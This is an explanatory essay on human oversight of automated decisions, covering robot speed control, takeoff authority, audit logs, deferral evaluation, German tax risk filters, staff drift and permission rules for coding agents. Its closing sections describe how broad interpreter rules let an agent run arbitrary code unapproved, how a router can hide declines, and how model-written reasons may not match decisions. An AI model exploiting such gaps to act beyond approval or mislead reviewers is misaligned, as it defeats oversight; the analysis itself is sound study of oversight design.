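In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and Witten/Herdecke University tested both forms of control with a real robot. Participants assembled four gearboxes with a robot arm that held and placed parts. In one group, the arm always moved at 65% of its maximum speed. In another, a camera measured the distance between the arm and the person's head and hands five times a second. The arm ran at full speed beyond 75 centimeters, slowed as the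 person came closer, and stopped at 25 centimeters. The third group could set the speed with buttons for 30%, 65% and 100%.

| | Fixed speed | Speed follows distance | Person sets speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Average robot time per gearbox | 446 seconds | 320 seconds | 381 seconds |
| Flow (absorption in the work) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Perceived demands | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

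The automatic system was fastest, and people who used it reported more flow than those with the fixed speed. People with the buttons reported more autonomy than the fixed-speed group, but also higher demands. Satisfaction with the robot didn't differ measurably between the groups. The researchers conclude that their results don't consistently favor either form of control.

The experiment had only six people in one group, so it could easily have missed real differences. The advantage in speed was also partly built in, because the robot with the fixed speed could never go above 65%. The engineers wrote the rule that slowed the robot near a person's hands, so even the automatic system followed a policy set by people.

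The researchers report that the people with buttons changed the speed about once on average and at most five times, and one person never changed it. Most of them soon raised the speed from 65% to the maximum. Their perceived demands fell from 3.1 on the first gearbox to 1.7 on the last, when the other groups reported about 1.4. Demands fell in every group, so practice explains some of this. But control is probably also less tiring when a choice lasts until the operator changes it than when she has to renew it every ten seconds.

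*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* cites a 2022 review by Calhoun, who argues for keeping authority with people and found ten times as many publications on adaptive as on adaptable automation. Earlier comparisons, including those Inagaki reviews, had conflicting results. Hancock and colleagues found in 1991 that people managed resources better when they decided when to automate another task. Harris and colleagues found in 1993 that tired people were less likely to turn automation on when they were supposed to, and in 1994 that switching by hand might help less when workload changed suddenly.

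### An engine failure during takeoff

Those last two findings support Inagaki's argument that a machine sometimes needs the authority to act without asking. He draws on a point by Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, that people have the least attention to spare for a machine when they most need its help. If a pilot had time to instruct and supervise the machine, she could probably do the task herself.

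Inagaki's main example is an engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating down the runway. The standard rule is that the pilot stops if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise takes off and then makes an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to slow the aircraft. The alert may be false, and a burst tire or a bird strike can look like an engine failure.

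Inagaki built a mathematical model of this decision that compares the expected losses after an alert. He proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate because she can't tell whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation.

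For example, using invented figures, suppose the computer chooses wrongly 5% of the time because of false alerts, and a pilot who decides in time chooses wrongly 1% of the time. If a late decision is as bad as a wrong one, the pilot is the better choice only while her chance of being late is below about 4%. She is very unlikely to be late when the plane's speed is far below V1, but close to V1 a moment's doubt is enough to make her late.

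A clearer display helps, but it may not be enough. An "Engine failure" alert means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki proved that for the pilot to keep authority throughout, the display must support the decision directly, for example by showing "Go" or "Abort". But when he tested this with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between the pilot and the computer.

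Some combat aircraft already have a system that takes control in an emergency. When the computer predicts a crash into the ground, it warns the pilot to pull up. If she responds with a hard enough maneuver, it leaves her in control. If she doesn't respond, it takes over and flies the maneuver.

### Authority that people grant in advance

A supporter of human authority can accept all of this, because people can decide beforehand when the computer may act. People then still control the policy, even when the computer controls a particular takeoff. Inagaki himself writes such policies as rules under which the automation takes over function F if a critical event E occurs.

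A small set of rules determines which mode the Aegis naval defense system uses in combat. In one mode, the operator controls everything. In another, the system prepares the weapon automatically, but the operator has to press the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, the ship defends itself without human input, because the operator may not be able to react fast enough.

Designers can even decide in advance that a system should not ask. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, an airliner's fire bell may stay silent until the plane reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time after V1, such as 25 seconds. The designers judged that an earlier alarm could do more harm than good.

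The document office could do the same on a smaller scale. If the last mail truck leaves at 5 p.m., the manager could rule that from 4:45 the office will use the AI's reading of an address unless a clerk has corrected it, except on letters containing checks. Nobody would have to approve each address, but the manager would have chosen the deadline and the exception.

Inagaki's argument is therefore a good reason to let a machine act without approval, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the policy. A strong reason would require emergencies that need a fast response and that people can't describe beforehand. In his example, speeds just below V1 come closest, because the best choice there depends partly on whether the pilot is hesitating, which a rule based on speed alone ignores. An airline could test and approve a more complicated rule, or keep the simple one and accept that it will sometimes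 give authority to the wrong side.

Rules written in advance also fail if the computer misreads the situation, and Inagaki points out that watching for such failures gives the operator another task. The operator also needs a reliable way to take back control. Before an Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994, the pilot had accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing. He decided to land anyway but didn't follow the procedure for canceling the command. As he pushed the aircraft down, the autopilot treated his efforts as a disturbance and pushed up harder.

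An overnight coding agent rarely faces an emergency like this. Its user can let it take steps she can undo in the morning and have it leave the rest until she is back. Even the high-stakes changes that Anthropic advises people to review themselves can mostly wait a few hours. A service that fails at 3 a.m. may need repair sooner, but a team can list in its rules the repairs the agent may make before anyone wakes up.

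## Can someone check afterwards why a case went where it did?

Suppose a coding agent restarts a failed service at 3 a.m. under a rule its team wrote. In the morning, the team can ask whether the agent followed the rule, whether the same facts would lead to the same decision again, and whether the agent was a better choice than an engineer woken up to do it.

A team with a good answer to one of these questions may still know little about the others. An office could follow its cutoff perfectly for years, and be able to reproduce every assignment, while sending all its damaged scans to clerks who read them worse than the AI does.

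Under a threshold policy, an auditor can check all 1,000 documents with a few lines of code that test whether each one went where its score and the cutoff should have sent it. Any mismatch is an override or a fault. She can also reproduce each assignment from the log.

With proposal and approval, someone checking afterwards can confirm that a clerk answered before anything happened, but there is usually no rule for what the answer should have been. The clerk's decision can't be repeated either, because a clerk who sees the letter again a month later may remember it or be less tired.

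With automatic routing there is no written policy to compare the assignments with, so a reviewer can check only that each letter went where the router sent it. To reproduce an assignment, she needs the version of the router that ran that day. Under all three designs, she needs answers from both the clerk and the AI to find out which would have done better, and the office may have only one of them.

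### What the log has to contain

For the change-of-address letter that the AI read as number 17, a full entry under the cutoff of 0.90 would look like this:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The scanned image and any other data the AI used | Running the AI again |
| AI's answer and score | 17, at 0.80 | Comparing the AI with the clerk |
| Policy version | Version 12, with model version 3.1 | Finding the rules and the model in force that day |
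| Cutoff | 0.90 | Repeating the comparison |
| Assignee | Clerk 4 | Checking that the letter went where the policy sent it |
| Override | None | Telling people's exceptions from software faults |
| Outcome | Clerk's answer 11, which the resident later confirmed | Finding out who was right |

The cutoff alone isn't enough to explain where a letter went, because a policy may include exceptions such as the one for damaged scans. The office should also keep the AI's answer on letters that go to a clerk, and the clerk's answer should never overwrite it. The AI has already read these letters, so keeping its answer takes almost no extra work and lets the office compare the two answers directly later.

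Tax offices in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate had trouble with this kind of record. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state's audit court, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, found wrongly recorded data from taxpayers in almost 40% of the cases it examined. Officials had changed taxpayers' figures without marking the changes. The same item sometimes appeared under different codes in successive years, so nobody could compare the entries.

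### A readable cutoff on an unreadable score

The letter went to a clerk because its score of 0.80 was below the cutoff of 0.90. Anyone can follow that step, but it doesn't explain why the AI gave the letter 0.80 and not 0.92. The score comes from a trained model with a very large number of learned values, and no single value corresponds to a reason such as "the second digit is smudged".

An auditor who has the image and the model can clean up the smudge in a copy of the image and run the model again. If the score rises to 0.96, the smudge was enough to send this letter to a clerk. To find out whether the AI gives lower scores to, say, older people's handwriting, she would have to compare scores across many letters whose writers' ages she knows.

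Under a threshold policy, a reviewer can see what threshold the manager chose but not how the AI arrived at a case's score. A reviewer can fully trace a decision made by a rule about visible features, such as "handwritten letters go to a clerk", as long as people agree on what counts as handwritten.

### Running a language model again

An ordinary image classifier normally gives the same image the same score each time if the software hasn't changed, but a language model that assigns letters may give different answers for the same letter. It typically builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random, with likelier pieces having a better chance. Developers can switch off the random choice, but small differences can remain because a provider's computers may round numbers differently depending on which other requests they are processing.

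The log for such a router therefore has to include the letter, the exact instructions, everything else the model received, the settings and the model version. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never sees the agent's explanations, so an auditor who included them in the input would be testing a different decision.

She could then run the same request 20 times. If the model sends the letter to a clerk every time, the assignment was stable. If it does so 11 times, the original assignment was close to a coin toss, and an explanation of it would be of little use. She can't run this test once the provider retires the model. An office that has to justify its assignments years later could run a fixed copy of an openly available model on its own computers.

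The office could also have the model write a reason for each assignment. A clerk can check the reason against the letter, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may not match what produced the assignment.

### The missing comparison

There are no human answers for the cases the AI kept, and often no AI answers for the cases that went to people. This *missing comparison* makes ordinary performance reports misleading.

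Under the cutoff of 0.80, the AI in the document office keeps the 600 clean documents and reads 97% of them correctly. The clerks get the other 400, which include all the difficult ones, and read 290 correctly, or 72.5%. The AI would have read 276 of those 400 correctly, or 69%. A manager who saw only the 97% and the 72.5% might wrongly conclude that the clerks were much worse than the AI and give them less to do.

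*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a standard problem of causal inference. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the AI answers and one if a person does. The effect of handing over the case is the difference between them, but usually only one of them happens. Medical researchers face the same problem, since a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

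### Measuring a handover directly

Deferral to a clerk is easier to evaluate than a patient's treatment, because the AI can answer a case even when its answer won't count. If the office logs those answers, it has both the clerk's answer and the AI's for every case that went to a clerk. Each of these cases scores +1 if only the clerk was right, −1 if only the AI was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. The average score is the effect of deferral on the deferred cases.

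For the 400 documents the clerks received, this comes to (290 − 276) / 400, or 3.5 percentage points. Developers more often report the whole system's improvement, which here is 1.4 points (from 858 to 872 right answers). Palomba and colleagues prove that this improvement equals the effect on the deferred cases multiplied by the share deferred, here 3.5 × 0.4 = 1.4. A small overall gain can therefore come from a large benefit on a few cases or a small benefit on many.

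The auditor can also split the result by type, which would show the manager that the clerks' losses all come from the damaged scans.

Palomba and colleagues tried this with seven deferral methods on one artificial dataset and four real ones. On tweets labeled for hate speech, when the AI kept about 90% of the cases, people did about 29.5 points better than the AI on the rest. On pictures of galaxies, people did worse than the AI on the deferred cases unless the AI kept at least 70%. Even when it kept 80% or 90%, the gain from deferring was too small to distinguish from chance, so full automation would have done about as well.

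On chest X-rays, deferral improved accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points, while the gains for female patients were smaller and could have been due to chance. An average over all patients would have hidden this difference. The researchers conclude that deferral benefited men but not women, which slightly overstates the evidence, because a real benefit for women may have been too small for the test to detect.

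All of this requires somebody to know the correct answer, and it covers only the cases that went to people. These figures don't show whether a clerk would have done better on the documents the AI kept.

### Comparing cases on either side of the cutoff

Sometimes the AI's answers on the deferred cases aren't available. Palomba and colleagues give the example of a company that doesn't want to share them with an outside auditor. In a hospital where an AI has taken over part of the doctors' work, the doctors' answers on the AI's cases are missing. If a cutoff decides who handles each case, a partial comparison is still possible using *regression discontinuity*, a method Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced in 1960. Cases just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, but people handle one group and the AI handles the other, so a sudden jump in accuracy at the cutoff measures the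 difference between them.

Suppose a new version of the AI gives handwritten letters a range of scores around the cutoff of 0.80, and the office later establishes the correct reading of each one:

| AI's score | Read by | Letters | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 to 0.80 | Clerks | 400 | 352 (88%) |
| 0.80 to 0.82 | AI | 400 | 324 (81%) |

The clerks were seven points more accurate, with a margin of error of about five points. This slightly understates their advantage, because their letters were a little harder for the AI than the ones it handled. Palomba and colleagues correct for this by fitting a line to the results on each side of the cutoff and comparing the two lines at that point. If the AI's accuracy falls to 80% there and the clerks' stays at 88%, the estimated advantage is eight points.

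If clerks' time were free, the manager should raise the cutoff a little so that clerks get more of these letters. If a check costs a tenth as much as an error, the eight-point gain is worth less than the check, and she should lower the cutoff. In the artificial data, where the best division was known, the estimate was close to zero at the cutoffs with the highest overall accuracy, negative when people were getting too many cases, and positive when they were getting too few, as it should be.

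The result holds only near the cutoff because that is the only place where some similar cases go to a clerk and others go to the AI. The damaged scans score about 0.60, and all of them go to a clerk. If the manager applied the eight points to all 160 scans, she would credit the clerks with about 13 extra right answers. The earlier tests of the clerks and the AI showed that the clerks get 16 fewer right than the AI would.

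Even near the cutoff, the method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly there. If one faulty scanner causes all its letters to score 0.79, the letters just below the cutoff are a different group from those just above it. A sudden pile of letters at one score would be a warning. Palomba and colleagues note that data can disprove this assumption but can't prove it.

The method also needs many cases close to the cutoff. In the four real datasets, most of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers attributed this to small test sets or to small differences between people and the AI near the cutoff. The method requires at least a ranking of cases by score. A clerk who presses "yes" or "no" doesn't produce one, and neither does a language model that only names a destination.

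### What audit samples add

To learn about cases far from the cutoff, the office has to give some of them to both a clerk and the AI. It can do this with an *audit sample*, a set of cases drawn at random for checking, regardless of how the policy would route them. For each case, a clerk reads the document without seeing the AI's answer, and a senior colleague decides the correct reading.

The office can sample different types of document at different rates. Suppose the AI keeps the 600 clean documents and the 160 damaged scans, and the office samples 60 of the first and 80 of the second. It finds that the AI misread two clean documents and 32 damaged ones. That is 34 errors in 140 documents, or 24%, but damaged scans are overrepresented in the sample. Each clean document sampled stands for ten, and each damaged one for two, so the estimated total is 2 × 10 + 32 × 2 = 84 errors in 760 documents,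 or 11%. To make this correction later, the log must also record each document's chance of selection.

The clerks' answers on the same 80 scans show whether a person would have done better. If the clerks get 40 right and the AI 48, that supports leaving the scans with the AI, although the sample is too small to be conclusive. Unlike the comparison at the cutoff, a random sample works under any of the three designs, including a language model that produces no score.

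### Random checks in German tax offices

German tax law requires samples of this kind. Tax authorities there must investigate the facts of each case on their own initiative, including facts that favor the taxpayer, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, explain. Officials can't do that by hand for millions of returns. Section 88(5) of the Abgabenordnung, the fiscal code, therefore lets the authorities use automated risk-management systems to decide which returns need a closer look. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, the law that introduced these rules took effect on January 1, 2017. It sets four minimum requirements:

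- Random selection must send a sufficient number of returns to officials for full examination.
- Officials must examine whatever the system flags.
- Officials must be able to select returns for full examination themselves.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

Bavaria's system is a threshold policy in the sense used here. A filter compares each return with data the authorities already hold and applies rules and limits that people wrote. If the filter finds nothing, software can issue the tax assessment without an official seeing the return. Otherwise an official receives the return with notes on what to check, and should check only those points. Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022), the annual report of Bavaria's audit court, reports that 37.3% of almost 5.3 million income-tax returns in 2020 passed the filter without a note.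 The share was 51% for returns from employees, pensioners and savers, and 16.6% for returns with income such as business profits or rent.

Random selection is the only systematic way to get an official's judgment on the returns that pass. Its value depends on how carefully officials check them, and the audit courts found that many did not check carefully. In Bavaria, internal reviewers criticized the handling of 34% of 349 randomly selected cases. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz examined 488 randomly selected assessments at four tax offices and found defects in 293 (60%). On balance, the offices had set the tax more than €175,000 too low. They had examined these returns no more thoroughly than the ones with only a few flagged points. In four out of five cases, officials had done nothing to establish the facts behind the return.

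The auditors also counted cases where an official hadn't looked into something that needed it, so not every defect is a missed error. The state tax office replied that most of the cases predated its staff training and that officials had since begun to correct more returns. But careless checks do more damage here than elsewhere, because the authorities use these cases to judge the filter. Suppose 5% of the returns that pass the filter contain an error. Fully examining a random 200 of them should turn up about ten. If officials skim them and find only four, the authorities will put the error rate at 2% and may loosen the filter when they should tighten it.

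The records also didn't show whether the filter's notes led to more or less tax, according to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof. The working group responsible for evaluating the system had complained every year since 2011 that it had to rely on data collected for other purposes. The audit court concluded that the reviews took place only here and there and fell short of what the law requires.

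### Risk classes set by officials

Bavaria's officials also help decide how strictly the filter treats each return by putting the case in a risk class. Low-risk cases go through a lighter filter with different limits. This uses what officials know about a taxpayer but makes the allocation much harder to audit.

The instructions call for the highest class after large corrections in earlier years, but don't define "large". Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof looked at 890 cases in which officials had made corrections worth more than €2,000 in tax in each of three years. Only 8% were in the highest class, and 6% were in the lowest. Among 507 offices or teams dealing with employees' returns, the share of cases in the lowest class ranged from zero to 62.5%. The five highest shares all came from the same tax office, which suggests that local habit played a part alongside real differences in taxpayers'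 reliability. With criteria this vague, an auditor can't say for certain whether officials followed the policy. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) similarly found that a lack of rules for assigning the classes put equal treatment at risk.

Bavaria had planned to check whether officials' predictions were right but never did. The state tax office argued that software would first have to retrace an official's reasoning, and that if software could do that, nobody would need the official's decision. But the predictions can be tested without retracing the reasoning behind them. If thorough random checks found as many errors among low-risk returns as among the rest, the risk classes would be of little use.

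Bavaria's finance ministry has since chosen more training over the special quality teams that North Rhine-Westphalia uses for the random cases. In 2024 it began work on a comparison of the low and medium risk classes. In *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof accepts that the ministry has largely met its concerns, but gives no new figures on how well officials examine the random cases.

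### Secret rules

Section 88(5) also forbids the authorities from publishing details of the system if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. For example, if people knew that the filter ignored work expenses below €500 (an invented figure), some would claim €490 whatever they had spent.

When the law was still a draft, Lutter and Kreth (2015), two tax judges writing for German judges' associations, objected that confidential instructions and unpublished systems would shift too much of the legislature's power to the executive. A taxpayer can still contest her tax bill, but she can't find out why an official examined her return and not her neighbor's.

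An agency can keep a limit secret from the public and still show it to auditors. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof reported that 73% of the rules are the same in the regular and the lighter filter without revealing the amounts. An agency could also publish its error rates, the kinds of information the filter uses and the share of returns it selects at random. An insurer that pays small claims automatically has much the same reason for secrecy as the tax office. The document office has less, since most people who send in a change of address gain nothing by avoiding a clerk's check.

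Gaming also makes the comparison at the cutoff unreliable. If dishonest taxpayers cluster just below a known limit, the returns on either side are no longer alike, and a difference in errors may reflect the taxpayers rather than who examined their returns.

Random selection works even when people know the rules. Rhineland-Palatinate selects 2% of returns, after lowering the rate from 3% to match other states. A taxpayer who knew every limit and cheated just below them for ten years would have about an 18% chance of being fully examined at least once. If officials noticed such cheating in only 40% of the returns they examined, her chance of getting caught would fall to about 8%.

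## What happens when the cases, the model or the staff change?

Taxpayers who cheat just below a known limit change the mix of returns that reach the filter. The filter still applies its rules exactly, but they now fit the returns less well. This drift begins with the cases, but drift can also begin with the model, the staff or the policy.

If a registry introduced a form that neither the clerks nor the AI had read before, the document office would have no accuracy figures for it, so neither a manager nor a router would have good grounds for assigning it. A change in the proportions of familiar documents would do less harm. If the number of handwritten documents doubled, clerks would still read each one better than the AI, but they would have twice as many to read.

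A model's scores can change when its supplier updates it. Suppose a new version of the office's AI raises the score of every handwritten document from 0.75 to 0.82 but still reads only 75% of them correctly. With the cutoff still at 0.80, the AI now keeps all of these documents and the clerks get only the damaged scans, so the total number of right answers falls from 872 to 842.

People tire, learn and leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% early in the morning and 71.70% late in the morning.

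A policy drifts when people add exceptions one at a time and nobody reviews the total.

### The office after staff turnover

Suppose several experienced clerks leave the document office and the clerks' accuracy on handwriting falls from 87.5% to 70%, while everything else stays the same. The clerks now read 168 of the 240 handwritten documents correctly instead of 210.

| Policy | Human checks | Right before | Right after |
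|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 858 | 858 |
| Cutoff of 0.80 | 400 | 872 | 830 |
| Router using the old accuracies | 240 | 888 | 846 |
| Router using the new accuracies | 0 | – | 858 |

The cutoff and the old router each lose 42 right answers, so learning its rule from data did not protect the router against turnover. Both now do worse than the AI alone. The router still gets 16 more right than the cutoff, but only because it keeps the damaged scans away from the clerks, as it did before.

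The two designs differ in who has to notice the problem and who can fix it. The cutoff works on the AI's scores, and the AI hasn't changed, so the scores wouldn't alert the manager. Once she learns of the problem from another source, she can set the cutoff below 0.60 and leave everything with the AI.

If a router's estimates are fixed, somebody has to collect new answers from the clerks and retrain it. A router that keeps learning can correct itself if the office gives it the outcomes. The division of labor may then change without anyone at the office deciding to change it or even knowing that it has changed.

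If the log records both the AI's answer and the clerk's, the manager can easily track how often they disagree, and a rise is a warning that accuracy may have fallen. If their errors are unrelated and they never make the same mistake, they would disagree on about 34% of handwritten documents before the turnover and 48% after it. But disagreement would rise by about the same amount if the clerks had stayed just as accurate and the AI's accuracy had dropped from 75% to 60%. The office needs the correct readings to find out whether the clerks or the AI got worse.

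### How many documents to check

Suppose a senior colleague establishes the correct reading for a random sample of the handwritten documents that clerks have read. If p₀ is the clerks' old accuracy and p₁ the new one, the approximate sample size needed is

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

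| Clerks' accuracy falls from 87.5% to | Documents to check |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 35 |
| 80% | about 170 |
| 85% | about 1,440 |

To detect the large fall, the manager could raise an alarm if clerks misread nine or more of the 35. They would misread that many about one time in 40 at the old accuracy and about three times in four at the new accuracy.

These figures apply only if she knows the old accuracy exactly. If the 87.5% also came from a test, and she compares two samples of equal size, she needs about 85 documents in each to detect the fall to 70%.

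Whether a smaller fall matters depends on the cost of the clerks' time. If their time is free, they remain the better choice for handwriting until their accuracy drops below the AI's 75%, so a fall to 80% requires no change. If a check costs a tenth as much as an error, the AI becomes the better choice once the clerks' accuracy drops below 85%. The office would need well over a thousand checks to detect a fall that small, but missing it does little harm. At 84%, sending all the handwriting to clerks causes a loss equivalent to about two errors per 1,000 documents.

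Extra errors also build up while the office waits for a large enough sample. An office that checks 5% of its handwritten letters gets 12 results from every 1,000 documents, so it needs three such batches to collect 35. In that time, the new clerks will make about 36 more errors than the AI would have made on the same letters. The manager can shorten the wait by checking more letters after a change she knows about, such as several clerks leaving or a new version of the AI.

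### Checks on cases the router chose

The sample has to be random, because a router can hide a decline by choosing which cases people get. Suppose half of the handwriting is in neat capitals and half in joined script. The old clerks read 95% of the capitals and 80% of the script correctly, and the new ones read 90% and 50%. If the AI reads 75% of each correctly, a router that has learned these rates sends the new clerks only the capitals. The manager then finds that 90% of the clerks' work is right, compared with the old average of 87.5%, so the clerks seem to have improved.

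Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) caution in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that the expert accuracy they report covers only the cases the router sent to each expert. It measures how well the router chooses cases for the experts, and can be quite different from their accuracy on all cases.

Selection can also hide an improvement. If the router stops sending handwriting to the clerks after the turnover, it gets no more evidence about how well they read it. If the new clerks then improve to 87.5% with training, the router will still use the old estimate of 70%, and the office will lose 30 right answers in every 1,000 documents. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes the same problem and suggests occasionally sending people cases just to gather feedback.

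The document office could send a random 5% of its handwritten letters to clerks regardless of the router's choice. If the clerks are still 70% accurate, the office would lose less than one right answer per 1,000 documents. About 45 of these letters would be enough to detect a recovery to 87.5% accuracy, so the office would know after four batches. Regular audit samples serve the same purpose.

### Learning to defer since 2022

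In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) named changing environments as one of the main problems that learning to defer could not yet handle. In fraud detection, their example, criminals change tactics in response to the system and analysts change their minds as they learn. None of the methods they reviewed modeled such changes.

An organization also could not simply retrain a router on its own records, because the cases that people reviewed are too different from the ones the AI kept to represent them. Leitão and colleagues suggested using methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own choices without data on what the alternatives would have produced.

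Dang and colleagues have since built a method of this kind. After each case, their router receives feedback only on whether its choice was right. It usually picks the option with the highest score, but sometimes picks at random so that it keeps learning about the others. They tested it on 100,000 Reuters news items in four categories, with three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories and guessed at the other two. Over time, the categories each expert knew changed, and the experts were not always available. The router still sent most items to experts who could classify them.

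An office would need to change two features of the test. Some of the random choices were to answer with a random category, whereas an office would want to experiment only with who reads a letter. Random choices also became rarer, falling from half of all items at the start to about 3% by the end, so an office that lost its best clerks in the third year would be slow to notice.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* looks at changes in people's accuracy within a working session. It simulated experts labeling 50 pictures, based on the accuracy curves of three people who had labeled pictures online. One of the three became much less accurate after about the 30th picture. The team of AI and simulated expert got 90.4% of the pictures right with a router that ignored time, 93.8% with a router that had a separate setting for each position in the sequence, and 93.7% with one that also used a record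 of the expert's recent results.

Most of the gain therefore came from knowing how a session usually goes. Withholding all of the expert's recent results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. A manager could get part of this benefit from a timetable, such as by sending clerks fewer difficult letters after 11 a.m. But staff turnover doesn't follow a timetable, and recent results were more useful when the simulated expert departed from the usual pattern. They added as much as 0.58 points when the expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by an unexpected 15 points.

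The researchers also replayed the three people's real answers, 200 from each. The router that used recent results beat the one that ignored time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers did not test the method with working clinicians or moderators, and they warn that a running record of someone's errors could be used to monitor that person.

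Routing can itself change how accurate people are. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person whose accuracy depends on how many cases she has already received. Her accuracy rises while she warms up and then declines. In one example, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then falls toward 50%. Each case the router sends her brings her closer to the decline, so its decisions have to take into account that she may be needed for a harder case later.

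Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on four sets of images when the AI handles the same share of cases. The people in their simulation recover overnight but never during a session, so a break would make no difference. The router also has an exact count of the cases it has sent, but that count would be a poor measure of tiredness for a clerk who has other work.

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) adapts learning to defer for data that change over time. Researchers are now working on the problems that Leitão and colleagues listed, but the evidence about what happens when the people change still comes mainly from simulations and old recordings. We don't know whether these routers would detect turnover in a real office sooner than a manager who checks a monthly sample.

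### Adjusting the weight given to the AI

Instead of assigning each case to one side, an organization can combine two recommendations and change their weights as evidence arrives. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that does this. The decision carried out is

α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation),

where α is between 0 and 1 and the reference comes from a process that the organization has validated independently. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a portfolio in shares, the reference recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the organization invests 50%.

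The policy keeps a probability for each possible state of the market. When the AI supplies new evidence, a program updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the weight of the evidence for that state and rescaling them to add up to 1. It then computes a risk score, which rises when the probabilities are spread out, when they have just shifted sharply, or when the likely states are costly. A higher score makes a large α less attractive, and people decide how heavily the score counts.

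Dixon tested the policy on simulated markets and portfolios, with four kinds of AI and 500 runs of each. No person took part, and the reference was another investment process. The average annual growth was:

| Simulated AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
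| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The adjusted weight prevented almost all of the damage from the failing AI, but also much of the gain from the improving one.

In a separate comparison of six policies, with 100 runs for each kind of AI, this policy scored highest for three of the four kinds. A simpler method that pulls decisions back toward the reference scored highest for the fourth, an AI that was persistently poor. The comparison favored this policy because the score, Dixon's own measure of good governance, penalizes relying on the AI when risk is high, much as the policy does.

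A replay of real market data gives more reason for caution. Dixon degraded stored AI outputs, then restored their quality step by step. As quality rose, the policy increased the average weight on the AI from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

The document office shouldn't average the possible addresses, because a letter that might be for number 11 or number 17 would then go to number 14. But it could copy the updating, and use new evidence to change the share of letters that clerks read. It would still need known outcomes to learn from, and somebody would have to decide how cautious to be.

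### Rules that grow wider

Rules written by people can drift even if software applies them perfectly. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had handwritten at least one rule that let the agent run shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. These appear to be shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one.

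An interpreter rule can allow nearly everything, even though it looks narrow. A developer who is tired of approving the same Python test may allow all commands that begin with "python", just to stop those requests. The agent can then write a Python program that deletes files or sends data to another computer, and run it without approval.

Anthropic reports that the share of users with a broad rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. That share can rise without users becoming more careless, because rules stay in the settings until someone removes them, even if people write new ones at a steady rate. Some developers also work in disposable environments where a broad rule does little harm. The figures come from a company that was arguing for an automatic alternative, and they don't show how often a broad rule led to damage.

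A policy written by people may not reflect what they would choose if they saw all of it at once. For example, auto mode suspends a user's broadest rules. When she switches to another mode, all of them apply again, including any she wrote months ago and has forgotten.

### Learning from approvals

A coding agent could also infer from a developer's answers how often she wants to be asked, as the one in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) does. After each approval or refusal, Hedwig adjusts a statistical model that scores later actions on features such as the size of the change, how sensitive it is for security, and how often the developer approved or refused similar actions. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead with a note in the summary, and the agent stops to ask only about those below 0.20.

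After a developer approves changes to a file five times, Hedwig is less likely to ask about that file again. In the researchers' test, it also took an overall approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer preferred fewer check-ins, and it skipped asking about low-risk plans.

But a high approval rate mainly shows that most requests were harmless. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, three of them harmful. A careful developer who refuses those three has an approval rate of 97%, while a careless one who approves everything has a rate of 100%. Both pass the 90% mark, and the careless developer gives the program the stronger signal to ask less. Anthropic's testers showed how common careless approval can be.

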